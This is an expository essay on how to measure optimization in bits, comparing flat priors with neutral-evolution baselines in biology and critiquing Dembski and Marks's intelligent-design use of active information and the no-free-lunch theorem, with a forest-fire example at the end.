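| Supposed output | Random replacement | What the score includes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organism | A random clump of matter | Everything that separates a living thing from a heap of atoms | The atoms |
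| A genome | Random DNA, up to some maximum length | Whatever in the sequence helps the organism reproduce | A cell that can read DNA, and a place to live |
| The mutations that became fixed | A random subset of the mutations that occurred | The sorting of good mutations from bad | The ancestral genome and the supply of mutations |

The clump of matter has the same problem as the tray of ice. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, most of it water, and freezing that water would score about 90 billion bits. The genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million base pairs, so at 2 bits each it can score at most 9.2 million bits against random DNA. The whole genome is therefore negligible when the baseline counts arrangements of every molecule.

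Random DNA is closer to what people usually mean by evolved design, but DNA does nothing without a cell, and the cells that express it are also products of selection. The baseline also depends on the maximum length allowed. Each added base quadruples the number of possible sequences, so a flat prior over all sequences up to a maximum length puts about three-quarters of its weight on sequences of exactly that length. Much shorter sequences get almost no weight, even though some viruses have genomes of only a few thousand bases.

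The proposer's third comparison assumes knowledge of every mutation that occurred in a population over some period. It compares the population's actual reproductive success, perhaps measured by its size, with the average for hypothetical populations that kept a random subset of the same mutations. This fits the biology best of the three, because selection keeps or removes mutations but does not create them. The proposer also thought that only this comparison might be usable in practice.

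A flat prior over subsets of mutations still has the wrong weights, because it gives each mutation a one in two chance of being kept. In a population of 100 organisms, each with one copy of its genome, a new mutation that doesn't affect reproduction has only a 1 in 100 chance of becoming fixed, because each of the 100 copies is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones.

Suppose 1,000 mutations occur in this population, 10 helpful and 990 harmful, and selection fixes every helpful one and eliminates every harmful one. A flat prior over subsets of mutations gives 1 bit per mutation, or 1,000 bits. If the baseline is chance fixation and the mutations spread independently, each helpful one contributes 6.6 bits and each harmful one 0.0145 bits, for a total of 81 bits. Under the flat prior, 990 of the 1,000 bits come from eliminating harmful mutations, each of which would almost certainly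 have disappeared without selection.

### Functional information

Biochemists apply the second comparison to single molecules instead of whole genomes. According to Wikipedia's *Functional information*, a group led by the biochemist Jack Szostak originated the method in 2003. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, extended it to other complex systems. They define

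*I*(*E*) = −log₂ *F*(*E*)

where *E* is a degree of function, such as how strongly an RNA molecule binds a particular chemical, and *F*(*E*) is the fraction of all possible configurations that reach at least that degree. (RNA is a close relative of DNA, and also has four bases.) This is Yudkowsky's formula with a flat prior over configurations, and with the degree of function as the ordering.

For example, there are 1,048,576 RNA sequences of ten bases. If 1,024 of them bind the chemical at least as strongly as the one being scored, *F* is 1 in 1,024 and the functional information is 10 bits. The strongest binder scores 20 bits. The same molecule may score 10 bits for one function and 0 bits for another, and Hazen and colleagues accept this. According to Carnegie Science's *Complexity*, the core idea is that complexity only has meaning in the context of function.

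Equal weights have a different justification here than in 2012. Functional information can describe how rare a function is among the sequences on a list, and does not have to describe what would have happened without selection. A chemist can estimate that rarity by making random sequences and testing them.

The sequences have to be random. Counting the natural proteins that perform a function would give a poor estimate, because natural proteins are often related. Isakova (2026) attributes the way they are spread through the space of possible sequences to their evolution from common ancestors. A thousand similar proteins may therefore all descend from one that arose by chance.

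### Random proteins that bind ATP

Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, measured how often random proteins bind ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and cells use twenty main kinds. The experiment started with about 6 × 10^12 different proteins, each with 80 random amino acids, and repeated the following steps.

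1. Make the proteins from a library of random DNA, by way of RNA, with each protein attached to the RNA that encodes it.
2. Copy the attached RNA back into DNA, which stays with the protein.
3. Pass the proteins over beads that carry ATP, wash away whatever doesn't stick, and release the rest with free ATP.
4. Multiply the DNA that came off the beads with the released proteins, and use it to make the next batch.

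After eight rounds, the share of proteins that bound the beads had risen from about 0.1 percent to 6.2 percent. The binders belonged to four families, unrelated to one another or to any known protein. Keefe and Szostak then introduced mutations and continued the selection. Brem (2001) reports in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* that 34 percent of the final library bound ATP, and that the best protein bound ATP at least a thousand times more strongly than it bound the other nucleotides tested.

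Four families among 6 × 10^12 proteins is one in 1.5 × 10^12, or 40.4 bits. This is probably too high, because a protein that can bind ATP may get lost in an early round, when there are few copies of it. The usual estimate, which Szostak gives in *Close to a miracle* (American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology), is that one random protein in 10^11 binds ATP, or 36.5 bits.

There are about 10^104 possible chains of 80 amino acids, so producing one particular chain would score 346 bits. Binding ATP scores only about a tenth of that because, if the estimate is right, some 10^93 of these chains can do it.

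The 36.5 bits come from a library that was random but not uniform. The DNA contained unequal amounts of the four bases, and the third base of each random three-base group was never A, which reduced the number of groups that stop protein synthesis. On average, the random stretch was 7.5 percent asparagine and 2.6 percent glutamine, while a uniform library would have 5 percent of each amino acid.

The joins between segments of the DNA caused a larger departure. They allowed only asparagine, tyrosine, aspartate or histidine at four of the 80 positions, and only cysteine or tryptophan at another four. About one in 6 million of all possible chains meets these restrictions, so the library left out nearly all the chains that a flat prior would cover.

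This affects the estimate only if ATP binding depends on the amino acids at those positions or on the uneven mixture elsewhere, and it may. Brem reports evidence that the best protein holds a zinc atom with a motif containing two cysteines. Away from the joins, the library put cysteine at only about 2 percent of positions. If binding required one such pair there, binding proteins would be about five times as common in a uniform library, and the score would fall by a little over 2 bits.

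The estimate may also apply to pairs of a protein and an RNA rather than to proteins alone. Proteins from the first eight rounds seem to use their attached RNA to bind ATP, so Brem cautions that 10^11 proteins of this length might not include even one that works by itself. Brem also describes the estimate as the frequency of "any given biological activity", but the experiment tested only ATP binding, and a more demanding activity could be far rarer.

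The score also depends on the length of the chain, and a longer chain can lower or raise it. Suppose a function needs one particular string of eight amino acids, anywhere in the chain. A chain of 80 has 73 places for it, which gives 28.4 bits. A chain of 160 has 153 places, and the score falls to 27.3. Now suppose the chain must also avoid misfolding, and each extra amino acid has a 10 percent chance of ruining the fold. With 80 more amino acids, this requirement adds about 12 bits to the score. One would have to repeat the experiment at other lengths to find out which effect is stronger for ATP.

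Chemists often change the baseline deliberately. *Selection of a promiscuous minimalist cAMP phosphodiesterase from a library of de novo designed proteins* (2024) notes that fully random sequences rarely fold into well-ordered, soluble structures and rarely bind the small molecules that matter in biology. Its search used a library of designed proteins instead. The fraction of working proteins in such a library can't be compared directly with Keefe and Szostak's, because some of the optimization went into choosing the library.

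Selection may reach a function easily even if the function has a high score. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* (Sahakyan, Babajanyan and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of selection for stable folds, starting from random sequences. Stable proteins evolved with relative ease after a realistic number of amino acid replacements, and about half of them resembled simple folds found in nature. A flat prior measures the share of sequences that succeed, but selection can reach a function in small steps if some of the sequences along the way are already slightly better than their neighbours. Two functions with the same score may therefore differ greatly in how long they take to evolve.

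### A law of increasing functional information

*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023) proposes, as a law of nature, that the functional information of a system will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. The law is meant to cover non-living systems too, and a function may be as general as being more stable than other states. For sand dunes, the degree of function could be measured by the size of the smallest disturbance that would destroy the pattern.

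For the ten-base RNA molecules, chemistry fixes how many of the million sequences bind the chemical with at least a given strength, so the functional information for that strength never changes. But the strength that a population reaches can change. If selection replaces weak binders with stronger ones, a smaller fraction of sequences does at least as well, and the population's score rises. It has to stop rising at 20 bits, when the population has found the best sequence, unless the molecules get longer or selection begins to favour something else.

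It may stop well before that. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, distinguish gaining information from keeping it. In their models, which use a different measure of information, a population under constant selection eventually reaches a state where mutation undoes adaptation as fast as selection produces it. Many configurations are still undergoing selection for a function at that point, but the information no longer increases. They also note that changing conditions can reverse earlier adaptation. The proposed law is therefore too strong as stated, although it may fairly describe systems that are far from their limits and under roughly constant selection pressures.

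Applying the law outside biology also raises the cube factory problem again. RNA sequences of a given length form a definite list, but there is no such list for a dune. Giving equal weight to every arrangement of the grains produces a different fraction from giving equal weight to every possible outline of the surface. Whether functional information has increased could depend on that choice, particularly if the system's size or the list of configurations changes over time.

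### From sequences to structures

Even for RNA and proteins, where the list is clear, a flat prior over genotypes is not flat over phenotypes. In the genetic code, for example, DNA bases are read in groups of three called codons. Of the 64 codons, six stand for the amino acid leucine, but only one stands for tryptophan.

| What gets equal weights | Score for leucine | Score for tryptophan |
|---|---|---|
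| The 64 codons | 3.4 bits | 6 bits |
| The 20 amino acids | 4.3 bits | 4.3 bits |

The imbalance is greater for RNA structures. An RNA strand can fold back on itself when its bases form pairs, and six of the 16 possible combinations of two bases pair up readily. Each pair in a structure therefore multiplies the share of suitable sequences by three-eighths, which adds 1.4 bits. There are about 1.1 × 10^12 possible strands of 20 bases. About 58 billion of them have suitable bases for a loop held together by three particular pairs, while only 430 million, 135 times fewer, have suitable bases for one with eight. Both counts are upper limits, because a strand that could form a structure may fold into a more stable one instead.

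With a flat prior over the two loop structures, each has a probability of 1/2, so producing either scores 1 bit. With a flat prior over sequences, the three-pair structure scores at least 4.2 bits and the eight-pair structure at least 11.3 bits. If three-pair structures turned out to be common in nature, we might conclude from the flat prior over structures that selection favours them, but random sequences would be more likely to fit them than eight-pair structures even without selection.

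Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) relate evolution and development to algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a description can be, which is also the basis of the simplicity prior. If structures with short descriptions are generally produced by more sequences, a flat prior over sequences becomes something like a simplicity prior over structures. This doesn't require choosing a programming language, because the chemistry of folding determines how many sequences produce each structure.

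The flat prior over sequences is better justified than the one over structures. Mutation changes sequences, and structures follow from them, so probabilities should be assigned to sequences and then derived for structures. Everyone can agree that DNA sequence comes first causally, which is not true of side length or volume in the cube factory. This justifies choosing sequence as the variable, but weighting all sequences equally also requires mutation to produce each one equally often.

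### What mutation does without selection

Without selection, mutation and chance generally don't make every genetic outcome equally likely. Consider a DNA site where only A and C can occur, and suppose C mutates to A nine times as often as A mutates to C. If selection doesn't act on the site, the proportions shift until A is nine times as common as C, when the changes in the two directions balance. In the long run, the site therefore has A with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.1.

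The neutral baseline is the distribution of genotypes that mutation and chance would produce without selection. Suppose that, with all four bases allowed at a site, this baseline gives A a probability of 90 percent, C 2 percent, and G and T 4 percent each. If selection then favours one base so strongly that it is always found there, the scores are as follows.

| Base that selection favours | Neutral probability | Score against the neutral baseline | Score against a flat prior |
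|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.15 bits | 2 bits |
| G or T | 4% | 4.6 bits | 2 bits |
| C | 2% | 5.6 bits | 2 bits |

Keeping A at the site takes little selection, since mutation nearly always puts it there, while keeping C requires constant selection against mutation. The flat prior assigns the same number of bits to both outcomes. Over a hundred independent sites that all favour A, it gives 200 bits, while the neutral baseline gives 15.

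Measuring against a flat prior can also show optimization where there is none. Suppose selection does not act on a site, and A appears there 90 percent of the time, with the other bases making up the rest. Against a flat prior, this distribution carries 1.4 bits of information per site. A genome of a million such sites would appear to contain 1.4 million bits, none of them due to selection. Against the neutral baseline, the figure is zero.

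These figures come from the measure that Hledík and colleagues use, which compares two whole distributions instead of scoring a single result:

*D* = Σ ψ log₂ (ψ/φ)

Here φ is the probability of each possibility without selection, ψ is its probability with selection, and the sum runs over all possibilities. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It reduces to −log₂ φ, as in the table, when selection makes one possibility certain, but it also covers weaker selection. For example, if selection raises C from 2 percent to 50 percent and lowers A to 42 percent, leaving G and T at 4 percent each, *D* is 1.9 bits.

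Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, *D* needs no preference ordering, because it counts any change that selection makes to the probabilities, regardless of direction. This partly meets the objector's wish for a measure that doesn't need a person to specify the process's goal, although a person still has to identify selection as the process to switch off.

A flat prior over genotypes is right in a special case. If every base mutates to every other at the same rate, the neutral distribution of genotypes eventually becomes uniform, and completely specifying *n* bases takes 2*n* bits, as with random DNA. The justification for equal weights is then that mutation rates are equal, which biologists can test, and the weights change where the rates are unequal.

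### Genotypes, phenotypes and populations

The neutral baseline also deals better with the question of which variable to use. Hledík and colleagues calculate *D* at three levels: the state of the population (how common each genotype is), the genotype of a randomly chosen member, and its phenotype. They don't choose a new prior at each level. The neutral probabilities for populations determine those for genotypes, which in turn determine those for phenotypes. As a result,

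*D*(population) ≥ *D*(genotype) ≥ *D*(phenotype)

A coarser description can lose information but never add any. This rule did not apply to the cube factory, because each description had its own flat prior. Here the three numbers still differ, but they measure different things against a single baseline. For instance, the population figure is larger than the genotype figure when selection reduces the variety within a population without changing which genotypes are most common on average.

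At the phenotype level, experiments can estimate the baseline directly. Researchers have measured how active genes are in yeast and *E. coli* when their promoters, the stretches of DNA that control gene activity, have random sequences. If neutral evolution would make all promoter sequences of the same length equally likely, these measurements estimate the neutral distribution of gene activity. Testing random sequences then serves the same purpose as letting the cube machine run untended for a day.

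One simulation in the 2022 paper shows that selection can have a large total effect while barely affecting any one site. Each of 40 organisms has 1,000 sites, and each site has a helpful and an unhelpful version. Every helpful version raises fitness by 1 percent, and mutation is equally likely in either direction. Without selection, an organism has the helpful version at about half of its sites. Selection raises this to about two-thirds, which is only 0.088 bits per site but adds up to 88 bits for the phenotype. Someone checking the sites one by one might easily conclude that none were optimized.

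The 88 bits are also cheap to maintain. Selection can operate only if some members of a population have more offspring than others, and Hledík and colleagues measure this variation by

*C* = Σ *x* *w* log₂ *w*

where *x* is the share of the population with a given genotype and *w* is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. If half the population has a relative fitness of 1.5 and the other half 0.5, *C* is 0.19 bits. In the simulation it averages just 0.0012 bits per generation.

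The paper proves that population-level information can't grow by more than *kNC* in one generation, where *N* is the population size and *C* is averaged over the states the population might be in. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction, and 2 for sexual reproduction when selection acts on both parents. With 100 asexual organisms and the fitness differences just described, the limit is 19 bits per generation.

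For a population of 10,000 sexual organisms with *C* at 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits in a million generations. That is a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity of 6 billion bits. Hledík and colleagues doubt that human ancestors gained information anywhere near this fast, because some selection was probably strong, which makes it less efficient, and some later reversed.

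A result like this is a good reason to prefer the neutral baseline, because it connects the score to differences in the number of offspring within the population. No such limit can hold for information measured against a flat prior when mutation is biased. A population that started with an even mixture of bases would gain 1.4 bits per site from mutation alone, without any differences in fitness.

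### Turning selection off

In a simulation, one can obtain the neutral baseline by removing selection. *Does the information increase if there is no selection?* (Schneider Lab, 2002) does this with ev, a program in which simulated organisms evolve the places on their DNA where a protein attaches. With selection, these sites reach about 4.0 bits of information. In a run of 2,000 generations without selection, they averaged 0.11 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

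The difference is 13 standard deviations. AlexMennen proposed this score in 2012, but with random outputs as the baseline instead of evolution without selection. The lab also tried to calculate the probability of reaching 4.0 bits by chance, and its software returned zero. On an exact bell curve, the probability would correspond to about 127 bits, but 2,000 generations are too few to show whether the curve keeps its shape that far from the average. The run is therefore poor evidence for any particular number of bits, though it is good evidence that selection produced the information.

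Biologists can't turn off selection outside a computer simulation, so they have to estimate how mutation would behave alone, for example from parts of the genome that they believe selection doesn't affect. If selection does act on those parts, the baseline will include some of its effects and the scores will be wrong.

The baseline also depends on the starting sequence. The probabilities of 90 and 2 percent apply only after mutation has had time to erase the effect of the original sequence, and Hledík and colleagues find that information builds up over roughly 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate. Suppose the site started as C and mutates away from C with probability 1 in 100 million per generation. After a million generations without selection, it would still be C about 99 percent of the time, so keeping C would score 0.01 bits instead of 5.6.

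Both numbers are valid. The smaller one measures how much selection has contributed since the starting date, and the larger one measures how far selection keeps the site from the distribution that mutation alone would eventually produce. A comparison between two species has to use the same convention for both. A species with long generations may be unlikely to last long enough for mutation to produce that distribution.

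The neutral baseline also assumes that life would continue without selection. In a neutral model, every organism has the same expected number of offspring whatever its genes are, so the population stays the same size as its genomes decay. Real organisms with badly damaged genomes would die out, leaving no genotypes to describe. The baseline therefore describes a world that could not exist, in which the existing rules of inheritance still apply and only selection is removed. The random-output baseline similarly leaves a machine in place and replaces only its signals.

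Mutation rates also depend on selection, because selection helped produce the enzymes that correct copying errors in cells. If these enzymes correct some kinds of error better than others, they are part of the reason the site is usually A. The neutral baseline treats their effect as part of the background, just as the baseline for the cube factory left the saw and the tap in place. This is reasonable for measuring what selection does at one site today, but using it to score the whole history of life would leave out much of what selection has done.

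## The dispute over uniform search and intelligent design

Hledík and colleagues measured selection against the neutral baseline. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and Robert Marks, an electrical engineer, measure evolutionary searches against a flat prior instead, and argue from the result that evolution needs information from outside. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that natural laws alone could not have produced complex living things and that an intelligent agent must have been involved.

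### Active information

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, describe a search as an attempt to hit a target within a list of possibilities. Let *p* be the probability that one random guess hits the target when every possibility is equally likely, and let *q* be the probability that the actual search succeeds. They define three quantities:

- endogenous information, −log₂ *p*, is the difficulty of the problem for blind guessing
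- exogenous information, −log₂ *q*, is the difficulty that remains for the actual search
- active information, log₂(*q*/*p*), is the difference between them.

Suppose a genome has 20 sites, each with two possible versions, and only one combination works. There are 2^20 combinations, or about a million, so *p* is 2^−20 and the endogenous information is 20 bits. If a search finds the working combination with probability 1/4, the remaining difficulty is 2 bits, and the search's active information is 20 − 2 = 18 bits.

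The endogenous information is Yudkowsky's optimization power for reaching the target, calculated with a flat prior. A search that always succeeds gets all 20 bits, one that does no better than a single guess gets zero, and one that does worse gets a negative score. In Dembski and Marks's example, opening a lock with five ten-digit wheels within eight tries is a 13.6-bit problem, and knowing that every digit is even supplies 5 bits.

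The arithmetic is sound, but while Yudkowsky takes the bits to measure what a process achieves, Dembski and Marks take them to measure information about the problem that somebody built into the search. They therefore consider it inappropriate to describe evolutionary algorithms as creating new information. *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017), which Dembski co-wrote, goes further and claims that all current models of evolution need information from an external designer.

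"Information" is a misleading name for some of what the formula measures. Dembski and Marks treat repeated guessing as a source of active information, with two guesses counting as 1 bit and 1,024 guesses as 10. For the 20-site genome, 262,144 different guesses have a one in four chance of including the working combination, so they count as the same 18 bits. A computer that makes a million guesses per second could make that many in about a quarter of a second, without any information about the target.

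Blind guessing also works better than people tend to assume when the target isn't tiny. The Panda's Thumb's *Intelligent Design explained* (2006) quotes the computer scientist Thomas English, who notes that 916 random samples have a 99.99 percent chance of including a point better than 99 percent of the space, however large the space is.

### Equal weights from ignorance

Dembski and Marks justify the flat prior with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, the older name for the principle of indifference. Mind Matters' *No Free Lunches* defends the principle with the example of a die. Equal probabilities are wrong if the die is loaded, but someone who doesn't know it's loaded should still give each face a probability of one in six.

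This is a reasonable rule for placing a bet, but the probabilities describe what the gambler knows. If a die keeps landing on six, that shows only that the gambler was missing some information, because a cheat may have loaded the die or it may just be badly made. Van Fraassen found the same ambiguity between having no information about causes and assuming that certain causes are absent in earlier uses of the principle.

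The DNA site from the discussion of neutral evolution shows why the two should not be confused. If mutation alone leaves A at the site 90 percent of the time and C 2 percent, mutation has 1.8 bits of active information for the target A and −3.6 bits for the target C. The chemistry is the same in both cases, and nobody supplied it with information about either target. Dembski and Marks calculate 0.34 bits of active information per base for human DNA, because it can be compressed to 1.66 bits per base instead of 2. Over three billion bases, this comes to about a billion bits. The figure doesn't measure design, or even selection, because uneven mutation rates and the accidental duplication of stretches of DNA also make a genome more compressible.

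A commenter on the intelligent-design blog Uncommon Descent (2009) pointed out that if intelligence is the source of active information, every uneven distribution must have an intelligent source. This is because every uneven distribution favours some set of outcomes, and so has positive active information for that set. *Fitness surfaces and searches* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015) adds that the target can be any set of genotypes, including unfit ones, and that the "search" doesn't have to take fitness into account.

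The formula doesn't require a flat prior. Dembski and Marks mention in 2009 that other baselines can be used, and *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010) defines active information relative to any baseline distribution. Against the neutral baseline, mutation alone would score zero. The argument for a designer would then be much harder to make, because the baseline would already include the effects of known physical causes.

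### The no-free-lunch theorem

Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch* takes its title from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns a finite list of points, each with a value from a finite set. The function that assigns these values is called the objective function or, in biology, the fitness landscape. A search method visits points one at a time, without repeats, and may use the points already visited and their values to choose the next one.

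By the theorem, all such search methods perform alike when averaged over all possible objective functions with equal weight. More exactly, any event that depends only on the first *k* values found, such as finding a value above some threshold, has the same average probability for every method.

With three points, A, B and C, and values of 0 or 1, there are eight possible objective functions. One method tries A and then B. Another tries A and then B if A's value was 1, or C if it was 0. Each method finds a 1 within two tries on six of the eight functions. The second method uses A's value to choose the next point, but this gives it no advantage, because A's value doesn't help predict the others when all eight functions are weighted equally.

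The 20-site genome shows how much depends on the landscape. Suppose first that fitness is the number of correct sites, and that a search changes one random site at a time and keeps the change only if fitness rises. By Dembski and Marks's formula, even a search that starts with every site wrong needs on average only

20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 72 changes

whereas guessing without repeats takes about 524,000 tries. Now suppose that the working combination has fitness 1 and all the others have fitness 0. Starting with every site wrong, the search by single changes never finds an improvement and stays where it is forever. Its repeated visits to the same genotypes put it outside the theorem, but they only waste tries, so they can't be the reason evolution succeeds.

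*Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (Häggström, 2007) describes how Dembski applies the theorem to evolution in two steps. He argues first that a random DNA sequence has a negligible chance of producing a complex animal, and second that, by the theorem, no other method can be expected to do better than random choice. He concludes that natural selection must fail too, unless either the method or the landscape was designed to suit the other.

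### One mutation or a whole new genome

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, accepts the first step. He considers it reasonably safe to put the odds against a random sequence of up to three billion bases between 10^1,000 and 10^1,000,000,000 to one, which is about 3,300 to 3.3 billion bits. Blind search is hopeless at either end of that range, but a score uncertain by a factor of a million is of little use as a measurement.

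Häggström objects to the second step, which gives equal weight to every landscape instead of every genome. Those equal weights are a model of how the real landscape came about. He shows that choosing a landscape at random with equal weights is equivalent to drawing each genome's fitness independently at random, just as making all 36 results of two dice equally likely is equivalent to rolling two fair dice independently. Whatever genome a search tries next, its fitness is therefore a fresh random draw, which proves the theorem in a few lines. He compares the search to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

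If fitness values were independent, as the model assumes, a genome that differs from a healthy person's by one base would be no more likely to work than a completely random one. People carry new mutations and are alive, so the model is wrong. In real fitness landscapes, similar genomes tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström calls clustering. This allows a search by small changes to work, because a slightly better genome is likely to have even better ones nearby.

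Häggström points out that the theorem needs only independent fitness values drawn from the same distribution, so the values don't have to be equally likely. Working sequences can therefore be rare, but assuming independence still gives the wrong prediction. Suppose one random protein in 10^11 binds ATP, the usual estimate from Keefe and Szostak's experiment. A protein of 80 amino acids has 1,520 neighbours that differ from it by one amino acid. If binding were independent between neighbours, only about one binding protein in 66 million would have a neighbour that also binds. Families of related proteins that do the same job with different sequences would then be almost impossible.

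*Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), an earlier version of the paper, argues that the average gives clustered landscapes almost no weight. This answers the possible objection that the average treats them fairly because it includes every landscape. For example, if each of 100 points in a row has a value of 0 or 1, only 200 of the 2^100 possible landscapes change value at most once, so this simple kind of clustering has a probability of about 1 in 6 × 10^27.

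Anyone who uses equal weights is also unable to learn from evidence that a landscape is clustered. Häggström imagines testing 1,000 pairs of neighbouring genomes, each pair far from the rest, and finding that fitness is nearly the same within each pair but usually differs widely between pairs. A scientist would conclude that neighbours generally have similar fitness. Someone using the flat prior would still expect the fitness values of the untested genomes to be exactly as disordered as before the test. The prior therefore amounts to near-certainty that the landscape has no pattern and that no evidence could reveal one, although it was supposed to express ignorance.

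### Explaining the landscape

Defenders of the argument can accept all this and ask why the landscape is clustered. In 2000 the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who was not arguing for design, asked where the good landscapes that natural selection searches so well came from. Dembski answers that the information in the result must already have been in the landscape or the search method. He still defends this principle. In *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026), an episode of the podcast ID The Future, he discusses the idea that a search redistributes existing information and never creates it from nothing.

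*The Search for a Search* tries to measure how hard it is to find a good search method. Dembski and Marks represent a search by the probabilities with which it ends at each point, then place a flat prior over all possible sets of probabilities. They prove that finding a good search this way gets exponentially harder as the required active information increases. For the 20-site genome, if probability is divided at random among the 2^20 combinations, the chance that the working combination receives at least 1/4 is (3/4)^(2^20 − 1). Finding a search with at least 18 bits of active information would therefore require about 435,000 bits.

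This result depends on which searches are on the list. Suppose we list only searches that each always end at one particular combination. There are 2^20 of these, and only one ends at the working combination, so finding it takes 20 bits. Both lists treat all the combinations alike, and in both the average search is equivalent to a uniform guess, yet the number of bits for one is more than 20,000 times the number for the other. The same problem arose with side and volume in the cube factory example. Neither list has any connection to the searches that chemistry makes possible.

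Häggström explains the clustering by a regularity found throughout science, that similar causes tend to have similar effects. Changing one base leaves nearly all of an organism's molecules as they were, so its fitness will usually be similar too. In his 2005 version, he mentions that most single-base changes in humans have no detectable effect on fitness, which biologists attribute to the large amount of noncoding DNA. These explanations rely on ordinary biochemistry, and nobody has proposed a physical mechanism that would assign fitness to genomes by independent random draws.

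It is fair to ask why the laws of nature make similar causes have similar effects, but calling this regularity improbable requires a probability distribution over possible landscapes or laws. A flat prior over landscapes is a further assumption, and if it doesn't describe the real landscape, that is no evidence that someone designed it. The design argument first uses equal weights as a model of nature and then, when the model fails, uses them as the standard by which nature looks suspicious.

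One version of the rejoinder relies less on equal weights. Peter Jeavons, writing in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, argues from computer science that evolutionary algorithms work well only on problems with suitable properties and often need careful adjustment. He thinks this strengthens the claim that evolutionary mechanisms generally need considerable fine-tuning, though he acknowledges important differences between algorithms and biology. Programmers' experience is better evidence than a count of all conceivable landscapes. It shows that some landscapes are unsuitable, but it can't show how likely a suitable one was in a world with our chemistry.

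### Search under a simplicity prior

In his 2005 version, Häggström suggested looking for a prior that takes better account of all possible landscapes, though he thought the obstacles might be insurmountable. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) examined one candidate, the simplicity prior, which favours functions with short descriptions. They justified it by assuming that some unknown computer program generated the objective function.

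The no-free-lunch theorem holds exactly when rearranging a function's values among the points never changes its probability. A simplicity prior breaks this condition. Consider "needle in a haystack" functions, which have the value 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. A function with its needle at the first point on the list has a very short description, while most other positions take longer to specify. The first function is therefore more probable than most of the others, even though they are all rearrangements of the same values. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under a simplicity prior, some search methods do better than others whenever the list of points is long enough. This is true even when performance is measured by the average number of tries needed to find the maximum.

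The advantage is small in one respect. The average number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever method one uses. The reason is that needle functions are simple and hard to search at the same time. With 2^20 points, it takes about 20 bits plus a short rule to describe any of them, compared with at least a million bits for a typical random function. Needle functions together therefore keep at least some fixed share *c* of the probability, however long the list becomes. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every method needs (*N* + 1)/2 tries on average to find it among *N* points, so

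average tries over all functions ≥ *c* × (*N* + 1)/2

If *c* were one in a thousand, a search of 2^20 points would take at least 524 tries on average, and doubling the number of points would double this minimum.

The real constant may be far smaller. Everitt and colleagues also prove a bound for any search method that a computer can run, with a constant that depends on the length of the method's description. For a 100-bit description, the constant is on the order of 2^−100, which makes the minimum meaningless for a list of any practical size. The theorem rules out methods whose average number of tries grows more slowly than the list, but one method may still be enormously better than another.

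A simplicity prior also doesn't settle what kind of landscape evolution faces. In the 20-site example, fitness could equal the number of correct sites, or only one combination could have any fitness at all. Describing either landscape takes about 20 bits to identify the working combination, plus a short rule, so their prior probabilities are similar. Yet a search by single changes takes at most about 72 tries on average in the first landscape and can get stuck forever in the second. Biologists can distinguish the two by changing one site and seeing whether the organism still works.

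## A forest fire

A forest fire spreads wherever there is enough heat, fuel and oxygen. It has no output channel, and there is no agreement on what it produces, whereas both sides of the dispute over evolutionary search agree that the search produces genomes. In the 2012 exchange, each side suggested something to measure in a fire, but they did not settle how to score its optimization.

### What a fire might produce

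The most obvious candidate for the fire's output is the burnt area. Suppose a fire burns all of a 100-hectare forest, and a flat prior makes each hectare equally likely to be burnt or unburnt, independently of the others. The fire then scores 100 bits. If we divide the forest into square metres instead, the same fire scores a million bits.

The objector suggested counting the carbon-based molecules that a fire turns into carbon dioxide. Suppose the fire kills every tree but converts only a fifth of the forest's carbon. Under a flat prior over the converted share, four-fifths of the possible outcomes convert at least as much carbon, so the fire scores 0.32 bits. If every set of converted atoms is equally likely instead, nearly all sets contain about half the atoms, and the fire scores practically zero. The score also depends on when one counts, because dead wood gives off carbon dioxide as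 it rots. Over a century, the fire's main effect on this measure may be to release the carbon dioxide earlier.

The proposer later suggested a measure that takes speed into account. It compares the rate of oxidation under a flame with the average rate for all surfaces in some reference class, including any that are on fire. (Oxidation, a reaction with oxygen, is fast in a flame and slow in rotting wood.) Suppose a burning patch of ground oxidizes 1,000 times as fast as any other patch.

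| Reference class | Share of patches on fire | Flame's rate divided by the average | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forest, once all of it is alight | All | 1 | 0 |
| The surrounding district | 1 in 100 | 91 | 6.6 |
| The whole country | 1 in a million | 999 | 19.9 |

This baseline weights every patch equally, but the rates are measured, so it is better founded than a flat prior over rates. However, the score falls as the fire spreads through the reference class, which is odd for a measure of how well a fire burns things. As with the factory, the proposer left this choice to whoever defines the process.

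Heat is another possible output, but as with the tray of ice, the score would depend on how much of the surroundings the measurement includes. The remaining option is the final state of the forest, which is closest to the objector's description of fires as consistently selecting burnt forests from the possible futures.

### A hundred trees

A fire burns all 100 trees in a forest. An ordering ranks the forest's states by how many trees have burnt. At least four baselines are available, each suited to a different question.

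| Baseline | Probability that all 100 burn | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every set of burnt trees is equally likely | 1 in 2^100 | 100 bits | What share of the possible patterns of burning is this complete? |
| Every number of burnt trees is equally likely | 1 in 101 | 6.7 bits | How high is this total among the possible totals? |
| A spark lands in dry, connected forest | 0.9 | 0.15 bits | How unusual is this result for a fire in such a forest? |
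| There is no fire, and nothing burns without one | 0 | Infinite | Did the burning require a fire? |
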